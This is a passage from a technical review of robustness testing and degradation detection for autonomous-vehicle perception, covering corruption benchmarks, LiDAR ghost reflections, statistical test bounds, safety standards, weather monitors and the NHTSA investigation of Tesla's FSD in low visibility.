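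*MSC-Bench* (2025) has 16 kinds of damage and tests more combinations, such as a failed camera together with LiDAR crosstalk, because a car can have several problems at once. Dong and colleagues concede that no one can list every corruption a car may meet, but they checked their simulated weather against real bad weather and found that detectors performed consistently across the two. The benchmarks are therefore useful for the conditions they list.

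### What an average leaves out

MultiCorrupt rates a detector by the share of its normal score that it keeps when the data are damaged. If *M<sub>c,s</sub>* is the score under corruption *c* at level *s*, and *M*<sub>clean</sub> the score on undamaged data, the overall rating for *N* corruptions is

$$\mathrm{mRA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N}\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=1}^{3}\frac{M_{c,s}}{M_{\text{clean}}}.$$

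The detector DeepInteraction has a rating of 0.795. It kept 96.9% of its score on overexposed images but only 58.3% in fog. The fog figure is itself an average over visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 m, so the result in the densest fog was probably worse.

The rating leaves out any artifact that isn't on the list of tested corruptions. If DeepInteraction failed completely on an eleventh corruption, such as ghosts behind glass, its rating over all eleven would be 0.72, but its published rating would still be 0.795.

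Leaving out ghosts can also change which detector looks best. CMT has the highest rating on MultiCorrupt, 0.865, and BEVFusion has 0.830. If a test with ghosts were added, and CMT kept 40% of its score in that test while BEVFusion kept 80%, their averages would be 0.823 and 0.827, putting BEVFusion ahead.

A large number of test frames doesn't guarantee a wide variety of scenes. Kong and colleagues' nuScenes-C contains 144,456 point clouds, made by applying eight kinds of damage at three levels of severity to 6,019 original scans. Those scans come from 150 drives of about 20 seconds each. If none of the drives recorded a pedestrian's reflection, none of the altered copies will contain one.

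All of these ratings measure accuracy, not whether the detector's stated error is right. Malinin, Band and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shifts* for testing both together, because no model can be robust in every situation and one that isn't should at least report high uncertainty. Their test replaces a model's predictions with the correct answers one by one, starting with the most uncertain. If the total error drops quickly, the model was most uncertain where its errors were largest. A confident mistake about a ghost would be among the last replaced.

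In *MUAD*, Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022) trained networks to label every pixel of computer-generated street images in normal weather, then measured their calibration in fog, rain and snow. Two network designs each had a calibration error of about 1.4% in normal weather. In medium-intensity bad weather, the error rose to 32.4% for one and 10.0% for the other, and in heavy weather to 45.7% and 24.0%. Good calibration in clear weather is therefore a poor guide to calibration in bad weather, and the results on damaged nuScenes recordings in *Query2Uncertainty*, by Beemelmanns and colleagues, agree with this. Ensembles don't reliably fix the problem, since an ensemble of the better design had an error of 31.7% in heavy weather, compared with 24.0% for the single network.

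### Training on simulated weather

The simulations that damage test data can also produce training data. Kong and colleagues use the fog simulator by Hahner and colleagues, which takes a LiDAR scan from clear weather and processes its points one at a time. For a point at distance *R* with brightness *i*, it does the following:

1. It calculates how bright the object would still be through the fog, *i*<sub>hard</sub> = *i* e<sup>−2*αR*</sup>.
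2. It calculates the brightest return from the fog itself, *i*<sub>soft</sub> = *i* (*R*²/*β*<sub>0</sub>) *β i*<sub>peak</sub>. The factor *R*²/*β*<sub>0</sub> removes the effects of the object's distance and reflectivity from *i*, which leaves the strength of the laser pulse. *β* states how much light the fog scatters back, and *i*<sub>peak</sub> depends on the shape of the pulse and the density of the fog.
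3. If the fog is brighter than the object, it moves the point along the beam to where the fog's return peaks. Otherwise it leaves the point in place and dims it. With 50 m visibility, for example, a point 10 m away keeps 30% of its brightness.

The physics is sound, but training on this simulated fog raised PV-RCNN's average precision in real dense fog by only 1.4 percentage points. A likely reason is that most of the accuracy lost in fog comes from objects with few or no laser points, and training can't restore those missing points.

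MultiCorrupt and Robo3D use the same snow simulator, which scatters random particles around the sensor, in numbers set by the snowfall rate, and calculates how much of each laser beam they block. MultiCorrupt simulates snowfall of up to 70 mm per hour. In *Simulating Road Spray Effects in Automotive Lidar Sensor Models*, Linnhoff, Scheuble and colleagues (2022) simulate spray by placing clusters of false points in a plume behind a vehicle. They report that training on such data significantly improved detection in real spray.

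Real recordings seem to help more than simulated ones where both are available. *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026) compared training sets for detecting objects in snow with PV-RCNN. Adding some real snow recordings to clear-weather data greatly improved detection for all classes, and training on real snow alone did even better. The snow recordings come from a Canadian dataset with its own sensor and streets. If the test frames came from the same dataset, part of the gain may be due to the familiar sensor rather than the snow.

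### Why simulated ghosts are harder

The fog simulator changes one point at a time, using only that point's distance and brightness. This method can't add realistic ghosts to an ordinary recording, because simulating a ghost requires knowing where the glass is, how it is angled, how much light it reflects and which object the reflected beam hits next. That object may be behind the car, where the original scan has no data.

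Ikeda and colleagues decided against a full simulation of the street that would trace every reflected beam, because modeling several reflections takes a lot of computation and gives physically inaccurate results. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, doesn't simulate multiple reflections of a laser pulse. Mitsuba, a program that calculates how light travels through a scene, simulates them but needs extensive tuning for outdoor scenes.

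In their own recordings, the laser met the glass only at angles of incidence between 0° (head-on) and 40°. In the example of a car driving parallel to a glass wall, the line to the ghost meets the glass at 56°, outside that range. When a car drives along a street, its laser meets most shop fronts at such shallow angles, where glass also reflects more light.

Simulation has made some progress since. *MirrorGuard* (2026) studies mirrors that an attacker places near the road to deceive LiDAR. It includes 133 simulated drives with 38,336 scans. Each scan with a mirror is paired with an otherwise identical scan without one, so any difference between the two comes from the mirror. The drives vary the mirror's angle and size, the car's speed and the number of laser beams. A false object clearly appeared in 1,531 of the 19,168 scans with a mirror, or 8%.

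The study also checks real recordings against the rule that a false point should lie in a direction in which the sensor sees the mirror. All 1,343 false points in seven hand-labeled frames followed this rule. The geometry of a single mirror can therefore be simulated, as the mirror-image formula suggests. This answers only part of Ikeda and colleagues' objection, because a glass front is harder to simulate than a mirror. Glass lets most of the light through, and the ghost's brightness, which determines whether the sensor records it, depends on the angle, the coating and the dirt on each pane.

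Generative models can also produce new scans, by learning from recorded ones instead of calculating the path of the light. *OmniLiDAR* (2026) trains one for several kinds of weather and sensor. But its damaged training scans come from physical simulations of the kind described above, so the model can only learn effects that somebody has already simulated or recorded. A generative model trained on labeled ghosts might produce useful new examples, though an engineer would still have to check that each ghost's position is consistent with the law of reflection.

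### Whether robustness transfers

If robustness to listed corruptions carried over to unlisted ones, the gaps in the lists would matter less. The designers of early benchmarks hoped to measure whether it does. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) asks researchers not to train on any of its 15 corruptions, because the test is meant to show how a model handles image damage that was not in its training data.

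In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Taori, Dave and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to simulated corruptions hardly carried over to natural changes in the images. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped. For *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021), Mintun, Kirillov and Xie created corruptions that were deliberately unlike the standard ones. Several training methods that did well on the standard set did much worse on the new one. The methods had helped mainly where the altered training images resembled the corrupted test images.

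Recent driving research sometimes blurs the distinction between corruptions that are new to a detector and those it was trained on. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models*, describe Dong and colleagues' 27 corruptions as "out-of-distribution", but they trained part of their network on images with those same corruptions, at all five levels. This step raised average precision for cars in simulated rain from 56.8% to 86.8%, although some of the gain may come from the driving images used in the same step. The result is evidence that training on simulated rain helps with simulated rain, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle corruptions that were missing from its training.

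There is some evidence that training a detector to cope with missing sensors may also help it in unfamiliar weather. CMT was often trained with one sensor missing, but never with simulated fog or snow. On MultiCorrupt it kept 80.6% of its score in fog, compared with 58.3% to 76.7% for the other four detectors, and 83.3% in snow, compared with 74.8% to 77.4%. MultiCorrupt suggests that the training method contributed, but CMT also combines its sensors differently from the others, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. On overexposed images, CMT did worst of the five.

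*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) trained a camera-LiDAR detector only on clean recordings. The detector did better than the others under simulated fog, snow and motion blur, even when the damage affected both sensors at once. So a detector's design can help it handle kinds of damage that are missing from the training data. All of the detectors still lost accuracy, especially when the LiDAR data were damaged.

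Other findings are less encouraging. Dong and colleagues varied the training data in several ways, but none added much robustness. *ResLPR* (2025) reports that methods that train on damaged LiDAR data or clean it first have limited success across different kinds of damage. According to *Adaptive Augmentation-Aware Latent Learning for Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation* (2026), methods that use unlabeled recordings to adapt a network to new weather work only for the kinds of weather in those recordings. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) finds that robustness often remains limited when the shapes measured by LiDAR are badly damaged, and turns to radar instead.

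The lists of corruptions used in these tests change slowly. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) correctly trains on clean data and tests on corrupted data, but it uses Robo3D's eight corruptions from 2023. A good result on those eight doesn't show how a network handles spray or ghost points from reflections.

Training a detector on one kind of damage could plausibly help with another when both change the data in similar ways, as fog and dirt do by removing laser points. But training for fog might make the detector report more ghosts, the false objects created by reflections. Training with missing and weak points makes a detector better at finding a pedestrian in a handful of faint returns, and a ghost often looks the same. This is a guess based on how the training works, and a fairly small test beside glass walls could check it.

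### Counting encounters

To show that a car handles an artifact, engineers have to expose it to that artifact, and the number of independent encounters limits what they can conclude. If the system fails in a share *p* of encounters, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, solves

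$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a car goes through 200 test encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1.5% per encounter. One failure in 200 raises the bound to about 2.4%. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one encounter in 10,000 ends in failure, engineers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure.

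A bound of 1.5% still allows an average of up to 15 failures a day in a fleet of 1,000 cars if each car has one such encounter a day.

If a test includes no encounters with a hazard, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>0</sup> = 1 for every failure probability *p*, so a clean record is compatible even with a system that always fails. Driving more kilometers without such encounters doesn't change this. If a test fleet drives a million kilometers without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is about three per million kilometers on that mix of roads. But if the fleet met only ten ghosts behind glass, the upper bound for ghosts is 26% per encounter. In a business district where a car meets one every 10 km, the same test result would be compatible with up to 26,000 failures per million kilometers.

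The encounters must also be independent. Twenty passes at each of ten glass façades make 200 encounters, but if a given façade either always causes a failure or never does, repeated passes add no information. The bound is then based on only ten encounters, and is 26% instead of 1.5%. Frames must be independent too. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests a detector on 442 real fog samples in addition to simulated weather. A detector that made no serious error on any of them would have a bound of 0.7% per sample only if each sample came from a separate encounter. Frames from one drive through one bank of fog are not separate encounters.

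Two further mistakes make the bound look better than it is. The first is to fix a failure and rerun the same 200 encounters. A clean second run is weak evidence because engineers adjusted the system to those encounters, so they need new ones. The second is to test ten artifacts, state a 95% bound for each, and treat all ten bounds as jointly reliable at 95%. The chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident in all ten together, engineers have to replace 3/*n* with about 5.3/*n*, which gives 2.6% for 200 encounters each.

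Engineers can easily run 30,000 simulated encounters, but a test with no failures bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. Whether that bound also applies to the road depends on how well the simulator reproduces the artifact, which engineers can only check with real encounters.

### What the safety standards require

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even when no part of the car is broken. A typical case is a ghost pedestrian, where the LiDAR correctly measures the returning light but the software misclassifies it as a person. The standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The aim is to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable.

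Developers handle known hazardous scenarios by identifying the conditions that trigger them, improving the system or restricting its use, and testing the result directly. They have to search for unknown ones, for instance by driving long distances on varied routes or by randomly varying simulated scenarios, and then treat any they find as known. The standard requires a reasoned case that the remaining risk meets a criterion set in advance, but not proof that no unknown hazards remain. It also requires the manufacturer to keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on the road.

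An "unknown" scenario here is one the developers don't know about, regardless of whether the network has been trained on it. Researchers have published labeled recordings of ghosts for both radar and LiDAR, so manufacturers should count ghosts as known scenarios even if their own training data contain none. Developers should test them deliberately instead of waiting for one to appear on a long drive.

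The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much a search has missed. If testers have recorded *n* failures, and *k* types of failure occurred exactly once, the probability that the next failure is of a new type is about *k*/*n*. With 400 failures and 12 types that occurred once, that probability is about 3%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of roads in the test and to failures that somebody noticed. A confident error about a ghost object may go unnoticed in a recording if nobody checks what was actually there.

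ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification published in 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. It treats a dataset much like a safety-related component. Developers have to derive data requirements from the system's safety requirements, check that the data meet them, analyze what errors or gaps in the data could cause, and maintain the data as conditions change. A dataset for a city car would therefore need a stated requirement about glass façades, or a justification for leaving them out. Developers also have to plan how to monitor the system in use and what to do if conditions no longer match those assumed in training and testing.

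Neither document prescribes a number of encounters or a list of artifacts. A company could follow both and still choose too few tests, but it would have to write down its reasons, which an assessor could challenge.

### From a vague claim to a supportable one

"Our perception system is robust to adverse weather" is a claim that no test can support, because it doesn't specify the weather, the sensors or what counts as a failure. A version that a test could support might read as follows, with invented figures:

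> A car running software version 4.2, with LiDAR model A and camera model B, followed 200 different vehicles through spray in daylight. The tests took place on motorways with 0.5 to 1 mm of water on the surface, at 80 to 120 km/h and distances of 20 to 60 m. A failure meant that the system reported an object that did not exist, lost the vehicle ahead for more than half a second, or misplaced that vehicle's rear edge by more than 1 m while reporting a standard deviation below 0.3 m. No failure occurred. With 95% confidence, the failure rate in such encounters is below 1.5%. The tests did not cover snow, fog, darkness, low sun, dirty sensors or reflections from glass.

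When a test reports severity in physical units, as MultiCorrupt does for fog and snow, others can compare it with conditions on their own roads. Song and colleagues note that the five levels in Dong and colleagues' benchmark don't correspond to a measured visibility or snowfall. Readers therefore can't check a claim about "level 3 fog" against a weather report.

The definition of failure includes false and missing objects, because coverage leaves out both. It also includes errors larger than the stated uncertainty allows. A system that misplaced the rear edge by 1 m but stated a standard deviation of 1 m would pass, since the planner could keep a greater distance.

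Checking whether the stated 95% intervals are correct requires a different calculation, because even correct intervals should miss about 10 times in 200 encounters. If they miss 10 times, the true miss rate could still be as high as 8.4%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is close to 5% requires many more encounters.

The 200 encounters also support the claim only for version 4.2 with the old sensor. A new, more sensitive LiDAR may record ghosts that the old one missed, and retraining can change the errors in conditions that nobody meant to affect, so the tests need to be repeated after either change.

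## Detecting degraded sensing and responding to it

No set of tests covers every artifact, so a car also has to recognize while driving when its sensors stop giving usable data. Engineers call this degradation detection, and it triggers a warning or a fallback. It can't depend on the object detector's confidence, because a reflected pedestrian may get the same score of 0.92 as a real one. Instead, the car can compare sensors, monitor the differences between the tracker's predictions and the measurements (called innovations), check the data against physical facts, or run a separate network trained to recognize weather.

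### Conflict between sensors

The normalized difference between two distance readings can show that one of them is wrong, though not which one. Sensors can also disagree about whether an object exists. Suppose the LiDAR detects a pedestrian 20 m away and the camera detects nobody there. If the camera detects 95% of real pedestrians at that distance and reports a false one at an empty spot 5% of the time, this result divides the odds of a real pedestrian by 19. If fog has cut the camera's detection rate to 30%, the same result lowers the odds by only about a quarter. A conflict monitor therefore requires an estimate of how well each sensor is working, which is part of what it is meant to determine.

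Sensors can disagree even when they are all working correctly. Radar can detect a vehicle that another car hides from the camera, because the radar signal passes under that car. Two sensors that record 50 ms apart place a car crossing at 15 m/s in positions 0.75 m apart. A monitor with a tight limit on disagreement would raise a false alarm in both cases.

Comparing sensors misses errors that they share, such as a reflection in glass or a pedestrian whom fog hides from all of them. A car with only cameras can compare overlapping views, but a low sun may blind all the cameras that face it.

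### Repeated large innovations

A single large innovation may be chance, so a monitor adds up many of them. For one coordinate and *N* frames, it computes

$$S_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k^2}{P_k+R_k},$$

where *e* is the innovation and *P* + *R* its expected variance. If the filter's variances are right and the errors are Gaussian, the sum averages *N*. For 20 frames, or two seconds of LiDAR, it exceeds 37.6 only 1% of the time.

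If the innovations are twice as large as the filter predicts, the sum averages 80, and the monitor raises an alarm in about 98% of two-second windows. If they are only 20% too large, the alarm rate falls to about 16%. Over 200 frames, with the limit adjusted to keep the 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor would detect the 20% discrepancy 91% of the time, but 200 frames take 20 seconds.

The monitor must also count measurements that the gate discarded. Otherwise it computes the sum only from measurements that already agreed with the track, and the result looks normal however many the gate discarded.

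Large innovations can have causes other than degraded sensing. A car that brakes hard moves away from its predicted position even if every measurement is perfect. Comparing tracks helps distinguish these cases, because one vehicle's manoeuvre affects one track, while rain on a sensor tends to affect many at once.

A tracker's innovations, the differences between its measurements and its predictions, stay small when an artifact behaves consistently, like a ghost object behind glass or a cloud of spray that the tracker already follows. An object that the detector never reports produces no innovations.

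### Physical evidence

A car can detect some signs of bad sensing without identifying objects. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) compared LiDAR data from dry, rainy and foggy conditions. In dry air, the nearest detection is usually the ground. In rain and fog, it is much closer because the LiDAR detects droplets. Fog around the sensor also produces a ring of false points. The sensor detected less of the ground in rain and fog than in dry conditions.

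A LiDAR 1.8 m above the road whose lowest beam points 15° downwards should get its first ground return at 6.7 m. Hundreds of returns at 3 m in all directions would mean something is in the air. Missing ground returns are more ambiguous, since a wet road also reflects pulses away from the sensor.

A map with known surfaces makes a measurement of visibility possible. If a road sign at distance *d* returns a fraction *f* of its usual brightness, the fog formula gives

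$$\alpha = -\frac{\ln f}{2d}, \qquad V \approx \frac{3}{\alpha}.$$

If fog cuts the return from a sign 30 m away to 2.7% of its usual brightness, then *α* is 0.06 per metre and visibility is 50 m. Dirt on the LiDAR's cover could weaken the return just as much, but the car can use a second sign to distinguish dirt from fog. In this fog, a sign 15 m away would return 16.5% of its usual brightness, while dirt that blocked every beam equally would leave both signs at 2.7%. The car also needs to rule out simpler reasons for a faint or missing sign, such as snow stuck to it or a truck in the way.

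The same map can help identify a ghost. In the earlier example with a façade 5 m to the left, the straight line to the ghost crosses the façade after 9.0 m and continues for another 5.4 m. If the façade is a solid wall, the sensor can't have detected a real object there. If it is a shop window, however, a real customer inside could give the same result. The test also needs an accurate position for the car. With an error of 1.55 m, the average that Ikeda and colleagues measured for one of their mapping runs, a pedestrian standing 1 m in front of the wall can appear to be behind it. Nor can the map reveal ghosts reflected by the large windows of a bus, because the bus isn't on it.

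Brightness can also help identify a ghost. Suppose clothing reflects between 5% and 80% of laser light, and the glass reflects 10% on the way out and again on the way back. The ghost of a clothed person then looks like an object that reflects at most 0.8%, which is darker than any clothing in that range. But if the laser meets the glass at a shallow angle and 40% reflects each time, the ghost of a light coat can appear to reflect 13%, like an ordinary dark coat. This check is most likely to fail along a street of shop fronts, where shallow angles are common.

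Recording the whole waveform would show more, including the weak return from the glass itself and the drawn-out return from fog. But according to *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), full-waveform LiDAR is still used mainly in airborne surveys and research prototypes. Most cars would have only a few returns per pulse to work with.

### Trained weather detectors

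A separate network can learn to recognize weather in the LiDAR data. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data*, built one called AWNet that judges every laser point individually. For each point, the network outputs one number *f<sub>k</sub>* per class, from which an ordinary classifier would calculate probabilities. AWNet combines them into an energy score instead:

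$$E = -\log\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Probabilities depend only on the differences between the outputs, so outputs of (2, 2) and (−6, −6) both give each of two classes a probability of 50%. Their energies, however, are −2.7 and 5.3. A high energy can therefore indicate that a point has little support for any class, even when its probabilities are the same as those of a point with more support.

The energy score takes its name from physics, but it is only a number that training makes low for solid objects and high for weather. Piroli and colleagues first trained the network on ordinary nuScenes recordings. They then continued training on recordings that contained labeled weather points, using a loss that penalized energies above −5 for solid objects and below 5 for weather. The method classifies any point with an energy above a chosen threshold as weather.

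When the weather was the same in training and testing, AWNet wrongly flagged an average of only 0.51% of ordinary points while catching 95% of the weather points. Other tests used weather that was missing from AWNet's training. The table gives the share of ordinary points wrongly flagged at the same 95% detection rate, for AWNet and for Particle-VoxelNet, the strongest earlier network in these tests.

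| Weather in training | Weather in test | AWNet | Particle-VoxelNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | Spray | 0.86% | 18.15% |
| Spray | Snow | 7.19% | 23.10% |
| Simulated fog | Snow | 4.52% | 10.07% |
| Simulated fog | Spray | 21.24% | 28.57% |

The snow-to-spray result is impressive, especially because the snow recordings came from a 64-layer LiDAR and the spray recordings from a 32-layer one. In one comparison, starting from a network trained on the large collection of clear-weather recordings reduced the wrongly flagged share in spray from 5.69% to 1.39%, without additional weather labels. The fog-to-spray result was much worse. That network deleted a fifth of the points on solid objects, which makes it of little use to a detector.

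These percentages also depend on a threshold set at whatever energy catches 95% of the weather points in the test data, and a car in unfamiliar weather has no labels from which to find that energy. Piroli and colleagues partly address this by showing that a network trained on spray assigns similar energies to spray and snow, so one threshold could serve both. Both are airborne water, so the result doesn't show that the threshold would work for every new artifact. Networks trained on artificial fog and rain in a weather chamber performed poorly on outdoor recordings.

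AWNet also mistook some solid objects for weather. It gave high energies to some points on vegetation, which is loose and irregular like falling snow, and this got worse in unfamiliar weather. With a mirrored pedestrian, AWNet is more likely to make the opposite error and treat the reflection as a solid object, because its points form a compact human shape. The tests contain no such reflections, so whether AWNet would flag one is unknown.

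Simple filters that need no training are an alternative. They remove points with few neighbours, and one of them, DROR, adjusts the search radius to the distance from the sensor. In Piroli and colleagues' test, DROR found 88% of the snow points, and 85% of what it removed was snow. In spray, those figures fell to 64% and 51%, because spray forms dense clusters in which every drop has many neighbours. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* reaches the same conclusion about dense rain and fog. AWNet found 99% of the spray points, and 87% of the points it classified as spray were spray, although it had been trained on spray for this comparison. It took 15 ms per scan, fast enough for a sensor that records ten or twenty scans per second.

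*Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (2023), a later article from the same group, presents a way for detectors trained only in good weather to work in rain without retraining. Removing spray points can remove the false object they produce but can't recover a vehicle that the spray hid, so the software still has to mark the space behind the spray as unknown.

### Why most alarms can be false

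A monitor with excellent results in a test can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose an artifact affects one frame in 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of affected frames and raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. In a million frames, 100 are affected and the monitor detects 99 of them. It also raises 9,999 false alarms:

$$P(\text{affected}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{99}{99+9{,}999} \approx 1\%.$$

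At ten frames per second, that is 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

The same monitor's alarms are more likely to be right in heavy spray, because more frames are affected. If one frame in five is affected, 96% of the alarms are right. A test set in which half of the frames contain weather therefore makes a monitor look more reliable than it would be on roads where fewer frames are affected. Engineers need to know the rate of affected frames on real roads as well as the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.

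Other information can raise the probability that a frame is affected before the monitor checks it. If a rain sensor, the outside temperature or a warning from another vehicle raises that probability to one in ten, a single alarm is right 92% of the time. These sources don't help with a reflection in dry weather, though a map that marks glass façades might.

False alarms matter less when they affect only individual points. Spray makes up about 0.3% of the labeled points in Piroli and colleagues' spray dataset, so if a network wrongly flagged 0.86% of the ordinary points, nearly three quarters of the points it removed would be ordinary. But it would lose less than 1% of the points on solid objects, which a detector can usually tolerate if the lost points don't all come from one pedestrian. An alarm that makes the car brake needs a much lower false-alarm rate.

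### What waiting gains and costs

Several alarms in a row are stronger evidence than one. An alarm from the monitor above is 99 times as likely in an affected frame as in an ordinary one. If the monitor's errors are independent between frames and the artifact lasts, the probability that the data are affected rises from 1% after one alarm to about 50% after two and 99% after three. Waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 5 m.

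A weaker monitor needs much longer. If it raises an alarm in 70% of affected frames and 20% of ordinary ones, each affected frame multiplies the odds of an artifact by a geometric average of only about 1.8, including frames where the monitor misses it. Raising the probability of an artifact from one in 10,000 to 99% then takes about 24 frames. The car travels 60 m in that time, and glare at a tunnel exit may already be over.

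As with repeated detections of one reflection, the gain shrinks if the errors are not independent. Suppose one false alarm in ten comes from something lasting, such as a wet hedge that looks like spray, and repeats in the next two frames. Three alarms in a row are then right only about 9% of the time. More frames from the same view of the hedge hardly improve this figure, but an alarm based on different evidence, such as the brightness of a known sign, could.

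### The investigation of Tesla's system

In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after reports of crashes in poor visibility. FSD steers, brakes and accelerates, relying on cameras alone, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. The investigation concerns FSD's system for detecting degraded sensing, which is already in use on millions of cars.

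On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. NHTSA published two summaries that day, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed the preliminary evaluation and lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. The other opened the new case, estimates that 3,203,754 vehicles are affected, and adds six incidents for analysis.

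In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced its degradation detection system. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

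On 28 June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA, Tesla began to develop an update to the system. Tesla's own analysis concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. NHTSA wrote in March that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which vehicles had it.

Tesla has also presented its cameras as an answer to the problem, describing in an April 2025 earnings call a "direct photon-counting" capability that, by NHTSA's account, eliminates the degradation from glare. If this means using the sensor's raw values before ordinary image processing, it could preserve detail that the processing would lose. But it could not recover light beyond what the sensor can record, and better handling of bright light would not obviously help with dust. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In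 Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, as writing, "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio). The argument has some basis, since radar does add ghosts and other false detections, but removing it took away the only sensor in these cars that fog and glare barely affect, and therefore a check on the cameras.

It isn't clear from the filings whether or how FSD estimates the error in an object's position, so none of this shows that a learned variance failed. The alleged defect is that FSD fails to recognize poor visibility and warn the driver in time. It resembles the failures in earlier sections only in that the car kept driving as if it could see the road well enough.

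In July, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 detailed questions (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026), including which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognize. Tesla can answer that question only for conditions it has tested.

NHTSA also asks for figures that would let an outsider judge the monitor. For two versions of the software that recognizes poor visibility, it wants the number of training, validation and test examples with fog, glare and airborne dust, the threshold for an alarm, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases. It also wants to know how long the system takes to recognize such a condition once it comes into view, and how long it then takes to issue an alert. Another question is about a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which matters because accurate detection helps only if the driver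 notices the alert.

The nine crashes don't give a failure rate. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labeling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting. The July request covers monthly mileage by driving mode but not how often FSD encountered fog or glare, so even complete mileage data would give crashes per kilometre rather than failures per encounter.

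Most of Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA (2026) gave the company until 23 September to answer a question about changes that reduced false braking in poor visibility, including how those changes affected the detection of real hazards. By early October 2026, NHTSA had not announced a recall or the closure of the case.

### Speed and trusted range

Once a car has recognized that its sensing is poor, the simplest response is to slow down until it can stop within the distance that it can still observe reliably. If the trusted range is *D*, the reaction time *t* and the braking deceleration *a*, the speed *v* must satisfy

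$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le D, \qquad v \le -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2aD}.$$

If a car can trust its sensors out to 30 m, reacts in 1 s and brakes at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop within that range is 13 m/s, or 47 km/h. On a slippery road that allows braking at only 3 m/s², the highest speed is 39 km/h.

| Trusted range | Limit at 5 m/s² | Limit at 3 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 m | 22 km/h | 19 km/h |
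| 30 m | 47 km/h | 39 km/h |
| 60 m | 72 km/h | 58 km/h |
| 100 m | 97 km/h | 78 km/h |

These limits apply to a stationary obstacle. On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, both vehicles need room to stop, so each can use only about half the distance. "Trusted range" also has to mean the distance at which the system still detects a dark, partly hidden pedestrian, since a bright road sign may remain visible much farther away.

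The car should slow down before it enters the fog. If it is travelling at 25 m/s and can trust its sensors only to 30 m, it covers 25 m before the brakes act and hits a stationary obstacle at 24 m/s. Slowing from 25 to 13 m/s with gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes six seconds and 114 m. If a monitor detects fog only from false points around the sensor, after the car has entered it, the detection comes too late for gentle braking. The delay between an obscurity's first appearance and its recognition, which NHTSA asked Tesla about, is therefore important.

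A supervised system has to alert the driver as well as brake. If the driver needs five seconds to look up, understand the scene and act, a car at 25 m/s travels 125 m in that time. An alert that comes when the visible range has shrunk to 50 m is too late for the driver to avoid an object at the edge of that range.

### Planning with error bounds that may be wrong

A planner can also respond with wider margins around each object. One common approach is to allow a path only if the probability of a collision stays below a limit. Suppose a car wants to pass a pedestrian, and the planner allows a 0.1% chance that the sideways position error exceeds the gap. For a Gaussian error, the gap has to be 3.09 standard deviations:

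$$g = 3.09\,\sigma .$$

When the stated standard deviation is 0.15 m, the planner adds 0.46 m to its ordinary safety margin. If the real standard deviation is 0.6 m, the error exceeds that added distance 22% of the time instead of 0.1%, so the planner underestimates the probability by a factor of 220 even though its calculation is correct.

An engineer could drop the assumption that errors are Gaussian and use Cantelli's inequality instead. For any distribution with the stated mean and variance, the probability that the error exceeds *k* standard deviations on one side is at most 1/(1 + *k*²). Limiting that probability to 0.1% requires a *k* of about 31.6, which widens the gap from 0.46 m under the Gaussian assumption to 4.7 m. Few streets have that much room, and the bound still requires the correct variance. A conformal interval doesn't need the variance, but it has to be built from past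 errors in similar conditions.

Multiplying the standard deviation by four whenever a monitor raises an alarm would be correct in this example and would give a gap of 1.9 m. On a narrow street, the car would have to wait behind the pedestrian or pass at walking speed. Wider bounds help when the detector misplaces a real object, but they don't help when it misses one, and they make a ghost obstacle larger.

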